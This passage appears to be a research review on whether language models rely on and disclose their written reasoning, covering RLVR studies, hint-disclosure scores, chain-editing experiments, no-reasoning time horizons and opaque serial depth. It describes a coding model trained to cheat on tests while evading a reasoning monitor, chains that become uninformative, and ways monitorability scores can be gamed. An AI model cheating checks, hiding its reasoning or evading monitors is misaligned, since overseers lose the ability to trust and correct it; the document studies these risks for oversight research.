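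Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, express this as a theorem. For a given question, let p be the share of chains that are correct, α the probability of a right answer after a correct chain, and β the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one. If the groups are large, the average advantages are

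correct chains: (1 − p) × (α − β) ÷ σ

incorrect chains: −p × (α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training makes correct chains more common. If half the chains are correct and α is 0.9, a correct chain has an average advantage of 0.80 when β is 0.1, but only 0.14 when β is 0.8. When β is also 0.9, the advantage is zero.

Wen and colleagues assume that α exceeds β, because pretraining has taught models to connect sound reasoning with right answers, and they expect the gap to widen during training. But a skip-step model has no such gap, and in a model that is learning to answer directly, the gap shrinks as β rises towards α. The theorem therefore shows that RLVR improves steps the model already uses, but not that it makes a model start using them.

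In one study, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was more likely than its base model to produce at least one response in which both the reasoning chain and the answer were correct. This was true with one attempt and with 1,024. Another language model judged whether the chains were correct. The result concerns whether chains and answers are correct together, and the chains could have improved without the answers depending on them more.

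In the four-phase arithmetic run, next-token prediction kept the model producing an intermediate step that it didn't use. When only the final answer is rewarded, the reward doesn't depend on whether an unused step is correct or even meaningful.

### Forty tasks, before and after

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model with no previous RLVR training, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. The tasks included rotating a grid of numbers, counting the ones in a binary number and solving small Sudokus. Each task had its own training run with 20,000 examples, and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before its answer.

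Causal importance, measured by cutting the chain short, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, where the maximum possible score is about 0.69. Sufficiency, measured by giving the chain to another model, fell on 17 tasks.

Causal importance held steady or rose on about half the tasks, so RLVR did not reduce reliance everywhere. Where causal importance ended low, it had often started low. On eight of the worst tasks, it averaged about 0.1 at the start and quickly dropped to about 0.05, so RLVR mostly failed to create reliance on those tasks rather than destroying it.

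The text of the chains also changed. On a task that required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the chain shrank to a general plan without any intermediate grids. The change was even clearer in Llama-3.2-3B, which Yu and colleagues trained on the same tasks. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

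### Training without any reasoning

Causal importance also falls when a model reaches an answer early and then checks it at length, so low scores alone do not prove that the chains were useless. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second set of models on the same tasks with the same settings, but made them answer immediately.

On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 0.053 less accurate than the models trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one score was higher, the reasoning models' accuracy was 0.18 higher. The model evidently didn't need written steps to learn the tasks where both scores were low. This control compares separate models, so it cannot show by itself that the reasoning model ignored its steps, but together with the low causal importance scores it makes that the most likely explanation.

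Initial scores partly predicted final scores across tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This is expected from the theorem, because answer-only rewards can reinforce useful steps only if the model already writes some.

A rise in accuracy during RLVR does not reliably indicate that a model is using its reasoning more. Accuracy gains were only weakly correlated with changes in causal importance (0.17), and the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). They correlated more strongly with changes in sufficiency (0.57), but most of the increase in sufficiency came from tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

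The correlation between causal importance and performance was 0.59 and statistically significant for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 0.22 and not significant for the 7B model. Most of the 1.5B model's tasks still ended with low scores. More of the 7B model's tasks ended with higher sufficiency, but some still had a causal importance near zero. Switching to Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, produced similarly uninformative chains on the tasks Yu and colleagues tried.

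By contrast, training on the hardest level of competition problems in the MATH dataset raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Here the steps seem to have helped the model find the answer, so the reward strengthened them.

Even so, the reward did not ensure that the steps were correct. Yu and colleagues show a chain of thought from this experiment in which the trained model calculates the area enclosed by y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The model describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gets an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, but its area is also 4.5, so RLVR rewards this response as much as a valid derivation. The model's answer may well depend on its steps, even though they are wrong.

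### A few expert solutions first

If answer-only rewards can strengthen only steps that already help, giving the model better steps at the start should change the outcome. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to explain its solutions as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these explanations. They then ran the same RLVR training as before. The table shows the approximate final scores.

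| Expert solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The scores also kept rising during RLVR after fine-tuning had ended. The original model had not learned to use its steps when trained with the same reward, but the fine-tuned model came to rely on its steps more, presumably because the new steps made a right answer more likely.

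The fine-tuning covered the reasoning text but not the final answers, so it could not directly teach the model to answer from the question alone. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, the training loss included the answer, and corrupt steps made the question a better guide to the answer than the steps were. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning on clear solutions can prepare a model to use its steps, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on solutions and answers together would do the same.

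### Rewarding reliance directly

Yu and colleagues also tried to improve the steps without expert solutions, by adding one of their scores to the reward:

reward = correctness of the answer + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency)

To save computation, the researchers measured causal importance at ten points in the chain instead of at every token. A weight of 1.0 worked best. Adding either score to the reward generally raised both scores and left final accuracy about the same as with the ordinary reward. In three further runs with the causal importance reward, the model learned more slowly at first but again ended with accuracy close to that of the ordinary reward. On tasks where the model almost never found the right answer, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it carries no information about how to solve the problem.

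Once training rewards sufficiency, the score can stop measuring what it was designed to measure. The simplest way for a model to inflate it would be to copy the question into the chain, because the verifier could then solve the problem from the copy. Yu and colleagues therefore devised a stricter version that removes both the stated answer and paraphrases of the question from the chain. Sufficiency still improved on this version, so copying does not explain the whole gain.

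This control does not cover causal importance, which could be inflated in another way. The causal importance score is high when the answer stays improbable until the end of the chain. That may happen because the model needs the steps to compute the answer, or because it has become worse at answering when an experimenter cuts the chain short. Replacing an intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes to match would help distinguish these possibilities.

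The chains themselves give some reason for caution. In one example, a model trained with the causal importance reward has to find the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate. It writes two lists of three-digit numbers, then answers 557. The chain looks more concrete than the vague plan that the ordinary reward produced, but a reader can't check it because it doesn't show how the model calculated any of the listed numbers.

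Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a reward based on swapping chains. The model writes several chains and outputs for the same question. The reward for each chain is

[ln P(output given its own chain) − ln(average P(output) over all the chains)] ÷ length of the output

A chain receives a high reward if the model assigns the chain's output a much higher probability after that chain than after the others. The reward is zero if every chain makes the output equally probable. This can happen because the model ignores its chains or because they all lead to the same answer, so the reward is informative only when outputs vary.

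A model could also exploit this reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings, so that its chains predicted its outputs without informing a reader. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes in how the model gets from a given chain to an output. They tested the method on a coding model they had trained to cheat on its tests while evading a monitor that read only the reasoning. The monitor initially caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training without the penalty raised detection to 54.5%, but it also raised false alarms to 20.1%. When they rewarded longer chains instead, detection rose only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement.

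Another approach withholds the reward from chains that continue after the answer has settled. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained a probe to recognise this extra text. They trained it on chains that they had cut at each step to find where the model could first give the right answer. During RLVR, a correct response received no reward if the probe's average score for its steps was too high. On programming problems, the share of chains that the probe flagged fell from 27% to 8%. A length penalty shortened the chains but raised the share to 37%.

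Because the probe shaped the training, its scores are weak evidence of improvement. Parekh and Goyal therefore had GPT-4.1 judge 100 chains from each model without seeing the probe's scores, and the share it rated faithful rose from 49% to 73%. The probe could still distinguish the two kinds of text after training, so the model had not simply learned to evade it. The effect on accuracy is less clear. At the final checkpoint, the model solved about 24 of 131 programming problems, compared with 28 after ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance.

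Reinforcement learning on final answers changes how much a model writes after it reaches an answer, but it doesn't necessarily change how much the model relies on the steps before it.

### Disclosure improves early, then stalls

Other studies have tracked what models disclose during RLVR, and their results at first seem more encouraging. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 800 updates on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these. During training, they added misleading hints to test questions, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and had another model judge from the chain of thought whether the hint had influenced the answer.

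Their score is the share of hint-driven answers that the judge detects multiplied by the share of other answers that it does not flag, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows the average gains for the two models, with the later gains measured from the best score in the first 300 updates.

| Training data | Gain in updates 0 to 300 | Further gain in updates 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
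| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and some of it later disappeared when training used mathematics alone. However, part of this contrast between early and later training comes from the method. Xiong and colleagues compared the best of several early checkpoints with a single starting point. Even if scores only fluctuated around a constant level, the best early score would usually be higher than the starting score, and later checkpoints would tend to score below it.

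The early rise is unlikely to be only noise, because other researchers have found it too. Xiong and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), as having reported earlier that such gains appear early in RLVR and then level off or reverse. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a similar pattern in two of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs at the time. Its 13 evaluations measure monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating or the use of a hint. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little.

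OpenAI treats these runs as only two data points and warns that much more reinforcement learning could still reduce monitorability. Length limits encourage models to reason less. A model may also learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in a low reward, even if nobody grades the reasoning itself. Random drift could have the same effect.

Scores in Xiong and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the training data. Adding 600 updates of instruction-following training after 600 updates on the other subjects raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 in Qwen3-4B, and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the DeepSeek model. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and considerably on code. Better performance did not reliably lead to more disclosure. The DeepSeek model averaged 0.21 when trained on problems it could rarely solve and 0.39 when trained on easy ones,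 probably because it seldom received a reward to learn from on the hard problems.

Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the DeepSeek model's average score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192. OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, but OpenAI varied how long already trained models reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the response limit during training.

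### What the disclosure score can hide

Some hinted answers would have occurred without the hint. To allow for this, the score divides the judge's detection rate by the estimated share of hinted answers that the hint caused:

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and p₀ is how often it does so without the hint. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Be Monitored* that the result is only an upper limit on how often the judge detects answers that the hint caused. If the judge flags a share T of all hinted answers, the true rate lies between (T + R − 1) ÷ R and T ÷ R, and cannot fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The rate is at the upper limit if the hint caused as many of the flagged answers as possible, and at the lower limit if it caused as few as possible.

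The detection score can rise during training even if the chains become no more open. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, so R is 0.6. If the judge flags 30% of the hinted answers, the detection score is 0.5. If training then makes the model more resistant, so that it gives the hinted answer only 30% of the time with the hint, R falls to 0.33. The score rises to 0.9, although the judge still flags 30% of the hinted answers. The true detection rate after training could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

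RLVR may well have this effect, since Dhoot found that OLMo-3 was less likely to follow hints after RLVR than after any other training stage. It is unclear how much of the gain in Xiong and colleagues' experiments came from such a change. Reporting the lower limit at each checkpoint would help settle this.

### Why disclosure rose

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable outputs and more attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger reliance on the reasoning. Checkpoints with more predictable outputs (lower entropy) usually had higher disclosure scores. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and the DeepSeek model's disclosure score was −0.82. Disclosure was also higher when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and often lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning.

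This explanation makes sense because the hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt is more likely to mention the hint, whether or not its answer depends on the reasoning it writes. But the evidence consists of correlations across checkpoints, and attention doesn't reliably show what an answer depends on.

Xiong and colleagues tested reliance more directly by replacing the conclusion at the end of a chain and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. They combined this with a check on whether the model gave the same answer when it had to respond immediately after the altered chain. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher disclosure scores also tended to do better on these tests on most tasks, so reliance may have risen along with disclosure. The relationship was less consistent for the DeepSeek model. A model could also match the new conclusion by copying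 it, without using the steps that led to it.

### Matched models with and without reasoning training

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of the same sizes and architecture. After each reasoning step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it. They calculated the share of steps at which the activations and the text agreed.

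Reasoning training had no consistent effect on this share. The distilled model scored 0.106 lower at 32B, 0.056 higher at 14B and almost the same at 7B. Without one benchmark, the difference at 32B was only 0.012.

The kinds of mismatch changed more. At 32B parameters, the share in which the model kept writing after its internal answer had stabilised fell from 58% to 37%, while the share in which the internal answer and the text strongly disagreed rose from 7% to 29%. A monitor that had learned to recognise redundant text might miss many of these strong disagreements.

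Li and colleagues also tested whether the steps written after the answer stabilised were necessary. Across their models, cutting the chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. These steps may come later on average, and a later cut leaves the model with more of its reasoning, so the difference is weaker evidence than it seems. In a better test, replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

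These comparisons do not isolate the effects of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in fine-tuning and distillation. The same problem affects a result in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, where Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one reasoning step and made models continue from it. A distilled 7B model was less likely than ordinary models to carry the error through to its answer. This is not evidence that the model ignored its reasoning, because it may have detected and corrected the error, which requires reading the step.

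### Why these results are compatible

The findings of Yu and colleagues and of Xiong and colleagues do not conflict, because reliance and disclosure don't have to change together. A model might start to write "the professor says B, so I'll check B first" but still decide on B from the prompt alone. It would then disclose the hint while relying on its reasoning steps no more than before. The grid and Sudoku tasks had no hint to disclose, and they tested whether the answer depended on the steps.

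The models also differed in their earlier training. Yu and colleagues began with models that had no training in long reasoning, whereas both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned from long written solutions. Xiong and colleagues' setup is closer to the experiments in which models first learned from expert solutions and RLVR then increased their reliance on reasoning steps. The poor results on the 40 tasks therefore better show what RLVR does without such preparation than what it does in a typical reasoning model.

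The breadth of training may also matter. A model can more easily learn a direct rule for a puzzle when it trains on 20,000 examples of that puzzle alone, as the small arithmetic model did, than when it trains on a mixture of mathematics, code and science. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would be simple to train one model on all 40 tasks and compare its causal importance scores with those of the separate models.

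Li and colleagues' finding that models commit to an answer early is also consistent with RLVR that rewards only the final answer. This reward provides no direct incentive to stop once the model has found the answer, because a correct response earns the same reward with or without the extra text. Disclosure of hints can still improve while the average influence of the chain's tokens falls, because mentioning a hint anywhere in the chain counts as disclosure.

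## Task difficulty, model size and what models can do without steps

A model can skip its written steps only if it can reach the answer without them. The small arithmetic models could do this because three layers are enough to compute 2×9−19, and Qwen2.5-3B learned some puzzles equally well with and without reasoning. On harder problems, a model may need the steps to reach the answer. The level of difficulty at which this happens differs between models, and it rose sharply for the strongest ones in 2026.

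### Tracking boxes with and without steps

In the box-swapping task described earlier, a model tracks four letters through a series of swaps. Xin wrote 300 problems at each of six lengths, from 2 to 24 swaps. Each model solved every problem with written steps, answered it directly, and continued from a chain in which one arrangement had been replaced by a different legal one. The 25 models were ten versions of Qwen3, three of Gemma 3, three of Llama 3, eight checkpoints of OLMo 2 and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. These are the results for the post-trained versions of Qwen3:

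| Parameters | Chains correct up to the edit | Direct answers correct, 2 swaps | Direct answers correct, 4 or more swaps | Followed the edit | Returned to the true arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23% | 9% | 4% | 18% | 3% |
| 1.7B | 93% | 23% | 5% | 85% | 1% |
| 4B | 96% | 46% | 5% | 91% | 2% |
| 8B | 89% | 45% | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 14B | 100% | 58% | 4% | 100% | 0% |

The share of edits followed also rises with model size in the base versions of Qwen3, from 16% at 0.6B to 97% at 14B. It rises from 27% at 1B to 98% at 12B in Gemma 3, and from 7% at 1B to 73% at 8B in Llama 3.

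Xin counted a model as capable if at least half of its unedited chains were correct up to the point of the edit. The twelve capable models in these three families averaged 4.1% on direct answers to problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from picking one of the 24 possible arrangements at random. Every problem has an even number of swaps, which can reach only 12 of the 24 arrangements, so guessing among those 12 would be right about 8% of the time. The models therefore seem to have computed nothing useful about the longer problems when answering without steps.

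Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits correlated at 0.99 with the share of chains that were correct up to the edit. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B differ greatly in size, but they tracked the boxes about equally well (93%, 94% and 85%) and followed edits at similar rates (85%, 85% and 73%). Part of the 0.99 correlation comes from models too weak to carry an edit through. But when Xin counted only problems with correct earlier steps, larger models among the capable ones still followed edits more often (rank correlation 0.80).

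Xin concludes that larger models depend more on their steps even when smaller ones get the steps right, but the other outcomes suggest a simpler explanation, that larger models are mainly better at applying the remaining swaps correctly. When a capable model failed to follow an edit, it hardly ever returned to the true arrangement and mostly ended up with a different wrong one, as it would after a mistake in a later swap. Counting only the runs that ended in either the edited or the true arrangement, Qwen3-0.6B followed the edit in about 86% of them, and the larger post-trained versions did so in about 98% or more. Reliance on the written arrangement therefore seems to be high already in the smallest model, though it had few usable runs.

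Post-training made almost no difference to reliance in Qwen3 models of 4B parameters and larger. At 1.7B, the difference was 0.28 on problems with correct earlier steps, but post-training also raised the share of correct chains at that size from 53% to 93%. The post-trained models ran with thinking mode switched off, so this comparison doesn't cover long reasoning.

### A model that can skip may still use its steps

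Qwen3-14B could answer 58% of the two-swap problems without intermediate steps, so it could often have ignored an edited step and still given the correct answer. But it followed 99.6% of the edits across all 1,800 problems, which leaves seven or eight exceptions. Even if all of these were two-swap problems, the model followed at least 97% of the edits on the 300 problems of that length.

Models therefore keep relying on written steps while they need them, and don't stop as soon as they can do without them. Applying one swap to a written arrangement is easier than applying two to the original, so simplicity bias would favour the written step here, as it did in the arithmetic models trained on clean chains. The prompt may also have encouraged this reliance, because in its three worked examples each arrangement follows from the one before. Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually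 as direct accuracy rises, but there is no sign of this yet at 14B.

### The missing measurements during pretraining

Comparing finished models of different sizes can't show how reliance on intermediate steps changes while one model trains. The Qwen3 models all trained on 36 trillion tokens, while in Gemma 3 and Llama 3 the larger models also trained on more tokens. OLMo 2 was the only family in the study with public checkpoints of the same model at different points in pretraining, but its models were too weak for the task.

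No more than 1.4% of the 1-billion-parameter version's chains were ever correct up to the edit, although its training data grew about ninefold between the first and last intermediate checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 3% after both 1.9 trillion and 2.9 trillion tokens. The released version reached 20%, but it had also been through a training stage with a lot of mathematics, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number of tokens alone. With so few correct chains, how often the models follow edits is almost no evidence of how much they rely on the chains.

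This gap matters because the abilities to use steps and to do without them could develop at different times. A model might learn to use written arrangements early in pretraining and begin to skip them once it could do two swaps internally, much like the four-phase arithmetic model. It might also keep using them, as the finished Qwen3-14B does. A small finished model isn't a substitute for a large model halfway through training, since the small one may never become able to skip steps. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 also has checkpoints, but running them exceeded Xin's computing budget. An easier task, with three boxes or a single swap after the edit, might be feasible for the smaller checkpoints.

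### Errors planted in ordinary problems

Jia and Mu varied difficulty by using different benchmarks. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in at least three steps, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Some errors were numerical, such as a 2 changed to a 7, and others were verbal, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. They placed the errors about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain of steps, which gave 21,238 continuations. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

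The table shows each model's ordinary accuracy and how often the planted error led to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test set | Gemma accuracy | Gemma led astray | Llama accuracy | Llama led astray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 4% | 55% | 12% |
| MMLU | 75% | 22% | 41% | 63% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 58% | 41% | 40% | 66% |

The harder a test set was for a model, the more often the errors carried through to the answer. The type of error could have explained this, because the GSM8K chains contained only numerical errors and the others only verbal ones. Jia and Mu therefore also tested verbal errors on GSM8K and numerical errors on a set of hard arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The verbal errors misled Gemma only 6.5% of the time, so the low rate on GSM8K was not due to the errors being numerical. The numerical errors on the hard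 arithmetic problems misled it 64.5% of the time, 16 times their rate on GSM8K.

In a regression on all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance and the kind of error for 0.8%. Deviance measures how poorly a statistical model fits, and these percentages are shares of only the part that the regression could explain. The kind of error still mattered a great deal on some tasks. On the same hard arithmetic problems, verbal errors misled Gemma 18.6% of the time and numerical errors 64.5%.

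Some answers might also have been wrong without a planted error. Gemma solved only 58% of the BIG-Bench Hard problems, so some of its correct answers were probably fragile and could easily change in a fresh continuation. But the continuations that went wrong repeated more of the planted wording than those that were unaffected by the error, which suggests that the error did carry through in many of them. Two people also labelled 500 continuations by hand. On a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they judged that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the trend still holds but is less steep.

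On GSM8K, a model can do without any particular step and still need the chain, so Jia and Mu's description of the steps as "decorative" on easy tasks is too strong there. After a planted error, the model still wrote the rest of its solution, and it could recalculate the right number in writing because the question was still there. When Fu, Bao and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B's whole chain with a random one, the model lost nearly all its accuracy on the same test set.

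"Difficulty" also means something different here than in the box-swapping task. Among the subjects in MMLU, the errors misled Gemma least often on high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often on global facts (53.7%). Questions about global facts don't require long calculations, but a model that doesn't know the answer may have no reason to reject a confident false statement. Its answer then depends on the text, but an oversight team could not conclude that the model needs written steps to work the answer out.

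### Why older studies found that larger models rely less

These results seem to contradict Lanham and colleagues, who found that models beyond a certain size relied less on their reasoning steps. The main difference is the tasks. Large models could answer many of Lanham and colleagues' multiple-choice questions directly, such as those on easy school science, while no model in the box-swapping study could do four swaps without steps. On a task of fixed difficulty, reliance can rise with size while models are still learning to use the steps, then fall once they can solve the task without them. The peak in reliance at 13 billion parameters in Lanham and colleagues' study fits this pattern, as does Bentham and colleagues' correction for weak models.

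The two studies also measured different things. Lanham and colleagues compared answers with and without a chain to test whether the chain was necessary, while Xin tested whether the model used what it had written. On the two-swap problems, Qwen3-14B answered correctly both with and without a chain at least half the time, so it would look fairly independent of its chain on Lanham's measure, but Xin's edits show that it relied on the chain almost completely. Some of the apparent conflict could therefore arise even if both studies had tested the same model on the same problems.

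A larger model can also recover better from errors in its chain while relying on the chain just as much. Xin discusses work by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal in which larger models lost less accuracy when mathematical chains contained errors. Such errors are usually easy to repair from the question, unlike the edited box arrangements.

### Measuring unaided ability in human time

The published box-swapping results only cover models up to 14 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are far more capable. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses time horizons to measure what such models can do without steps. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In this study, the models had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought.

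Their main estimate used short-answer benchmarks in subjects that included mathematics, science, puzzles and computer security. After correcting for lucky guesses and giving each benchmark equal weight, they fitted a curve that can be written as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the human completion time, h is the time horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

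OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The researchers used models released from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is a little over three doublings, so the forecast implies a doubling time of slightly more than a year.

The interval is wide because success depends heavily on the kind of task as well as its length. GPT-5.5 got 100% on arithmetic and 97% on one set of exam questions, but 3% on KenKen, a number puzzle. The researchers recalculated the curve many times, resampling the benchmarks and questions and allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the horizon varied widely.

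Human time is also only a rough guide to the number of steps a model needs. People spend time reading and remembering, which a transformer can largely do in parallel, and a model may already know an answer that a person has to work out. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do three minutes of human reasoning inside its activations. Such horizons are better evidence of change between models on the same benchmarks than of what any one model does internally.

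### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The forecast was soon out of date. In September 2026 the same team tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

The estimate depends on the unusual assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, which left too few failures on long tasks to fix the position of the curve. The fitted horizon was 150 minutes on the short-answer benchmarks alone and 19 minutes with the imaginary ones added. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, it was 43 minutes. Removing the saturated benchmarks gave 9 minutes, although that probably understates Astra's ability because it excludes the model's best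 results.

Even on the 19-minute curve, Astra's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It would be 80% on tasks of only a minute and a half and about 22% on tasks of three hours. Astra would therefore sometimes fail without steps on tasks shorter than the horizon.

The raw scores are stronger evidence of rapid progress because they don't depend on imaginary tasks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Scores rose from 28% to 92% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and from 63% to 100% on a task that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups. Astra had a different instruction to answer immediately and gave one answer per question instead of eight, but these slight differences seem unlikely to explain gains this large.

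The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) warns that some of the decline in monitorability has been faster than the institute expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

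These tests show that Astra could solve many more problems without steps than earlier models could. It may still use the steps when it writes them, as Qwen3-14B did with two swaps. None of the tests involved editing a chain of thought. To find out whether Astra uses its steps, an editing experiment would have to include both problems it can solve without them and problems it can't.

### Better pretraining or a different design

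Models seem to get better at reasoning without intermediate steps as pretraining improves. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this relationship.

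These findings bear on the gap left by OLMo 2, because perplexity normally falls as a model trains on more text. The range of problems on which a model could skip its steps should therefore widen during pretraining. Whether it then starts to skip them depends on other factors, such as noise in its data and the rewards it receives later.

Astra's design may also have contributed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report that OpenAI had built the model with a new architecture, and draganover cites the same report as saying that Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before producing the next token. Public information does not show how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from better pretraining.

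### The limit set by the architecture

Researchers can compare such designs before training them by calculating their opaque serial depth, the longest series of simple operations between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three rounds, because the network can add four pairs, then two pairs, then the last pair. This is why depth grows with the logarithm of the network's width and of the text length.

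The result also depends on which parts of the calculation count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, count a token as a readable break in the path if pretraining on human material gave it its original meaning. They require that nobody has since added a new vocabulary for the model's private use or trained the tokens to encode internal states. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the depth, even if it makes the text hard to follow. For a standard transformer, their estimate is roughly

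depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running all the layers four times per token multiplies the depth by four, to 20,640, which is more than any open model with a readable chain of thought has. (The highest figure that Redwood Research found was below 17,000.) A thousand hidden reasoning steps of the kind COCONUT uses would raise it to about 5 million.

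But looping does not have to make a model deeper. A model that runs 60 layers twice has about the same depth as one that runs 120 different layers once. So a looped Astra would be consistent with the OpenAI chief scientist's statement that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

Depth limits what a model could compute between tokens, but current models can fall far short of that limit. Gemma 3 12B has an upper bound of 8,754 operations at its maximum text length, yet it was at chance on box problems with only four swaps. These problems need little depth. Although the order of the swaps matters, a network could combine them in pairs, which takes two rounds for four swaps and five for 24. The model had evidently not learned to do this, but the depth bound doesn't rule out learning it with further training.

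Extra tokens can also help without adding sequential steps. When the Astra team put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem, the model's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%, even though it still had to answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots in their 2023 experiments. The added numbers contain no intermediate results, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel. A model's failure to solve a problem unaided must therefore be due partly to too little parallel computation rather than too few sequential steps.

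Removing written steps during training, as Deng and colleagues did with multiplication, also leaves opaque serial depth unchanged, because the network keeps the same layers. So two checkpoints of one model can have the same depth but differ greatly in which problems they can solve without steps.
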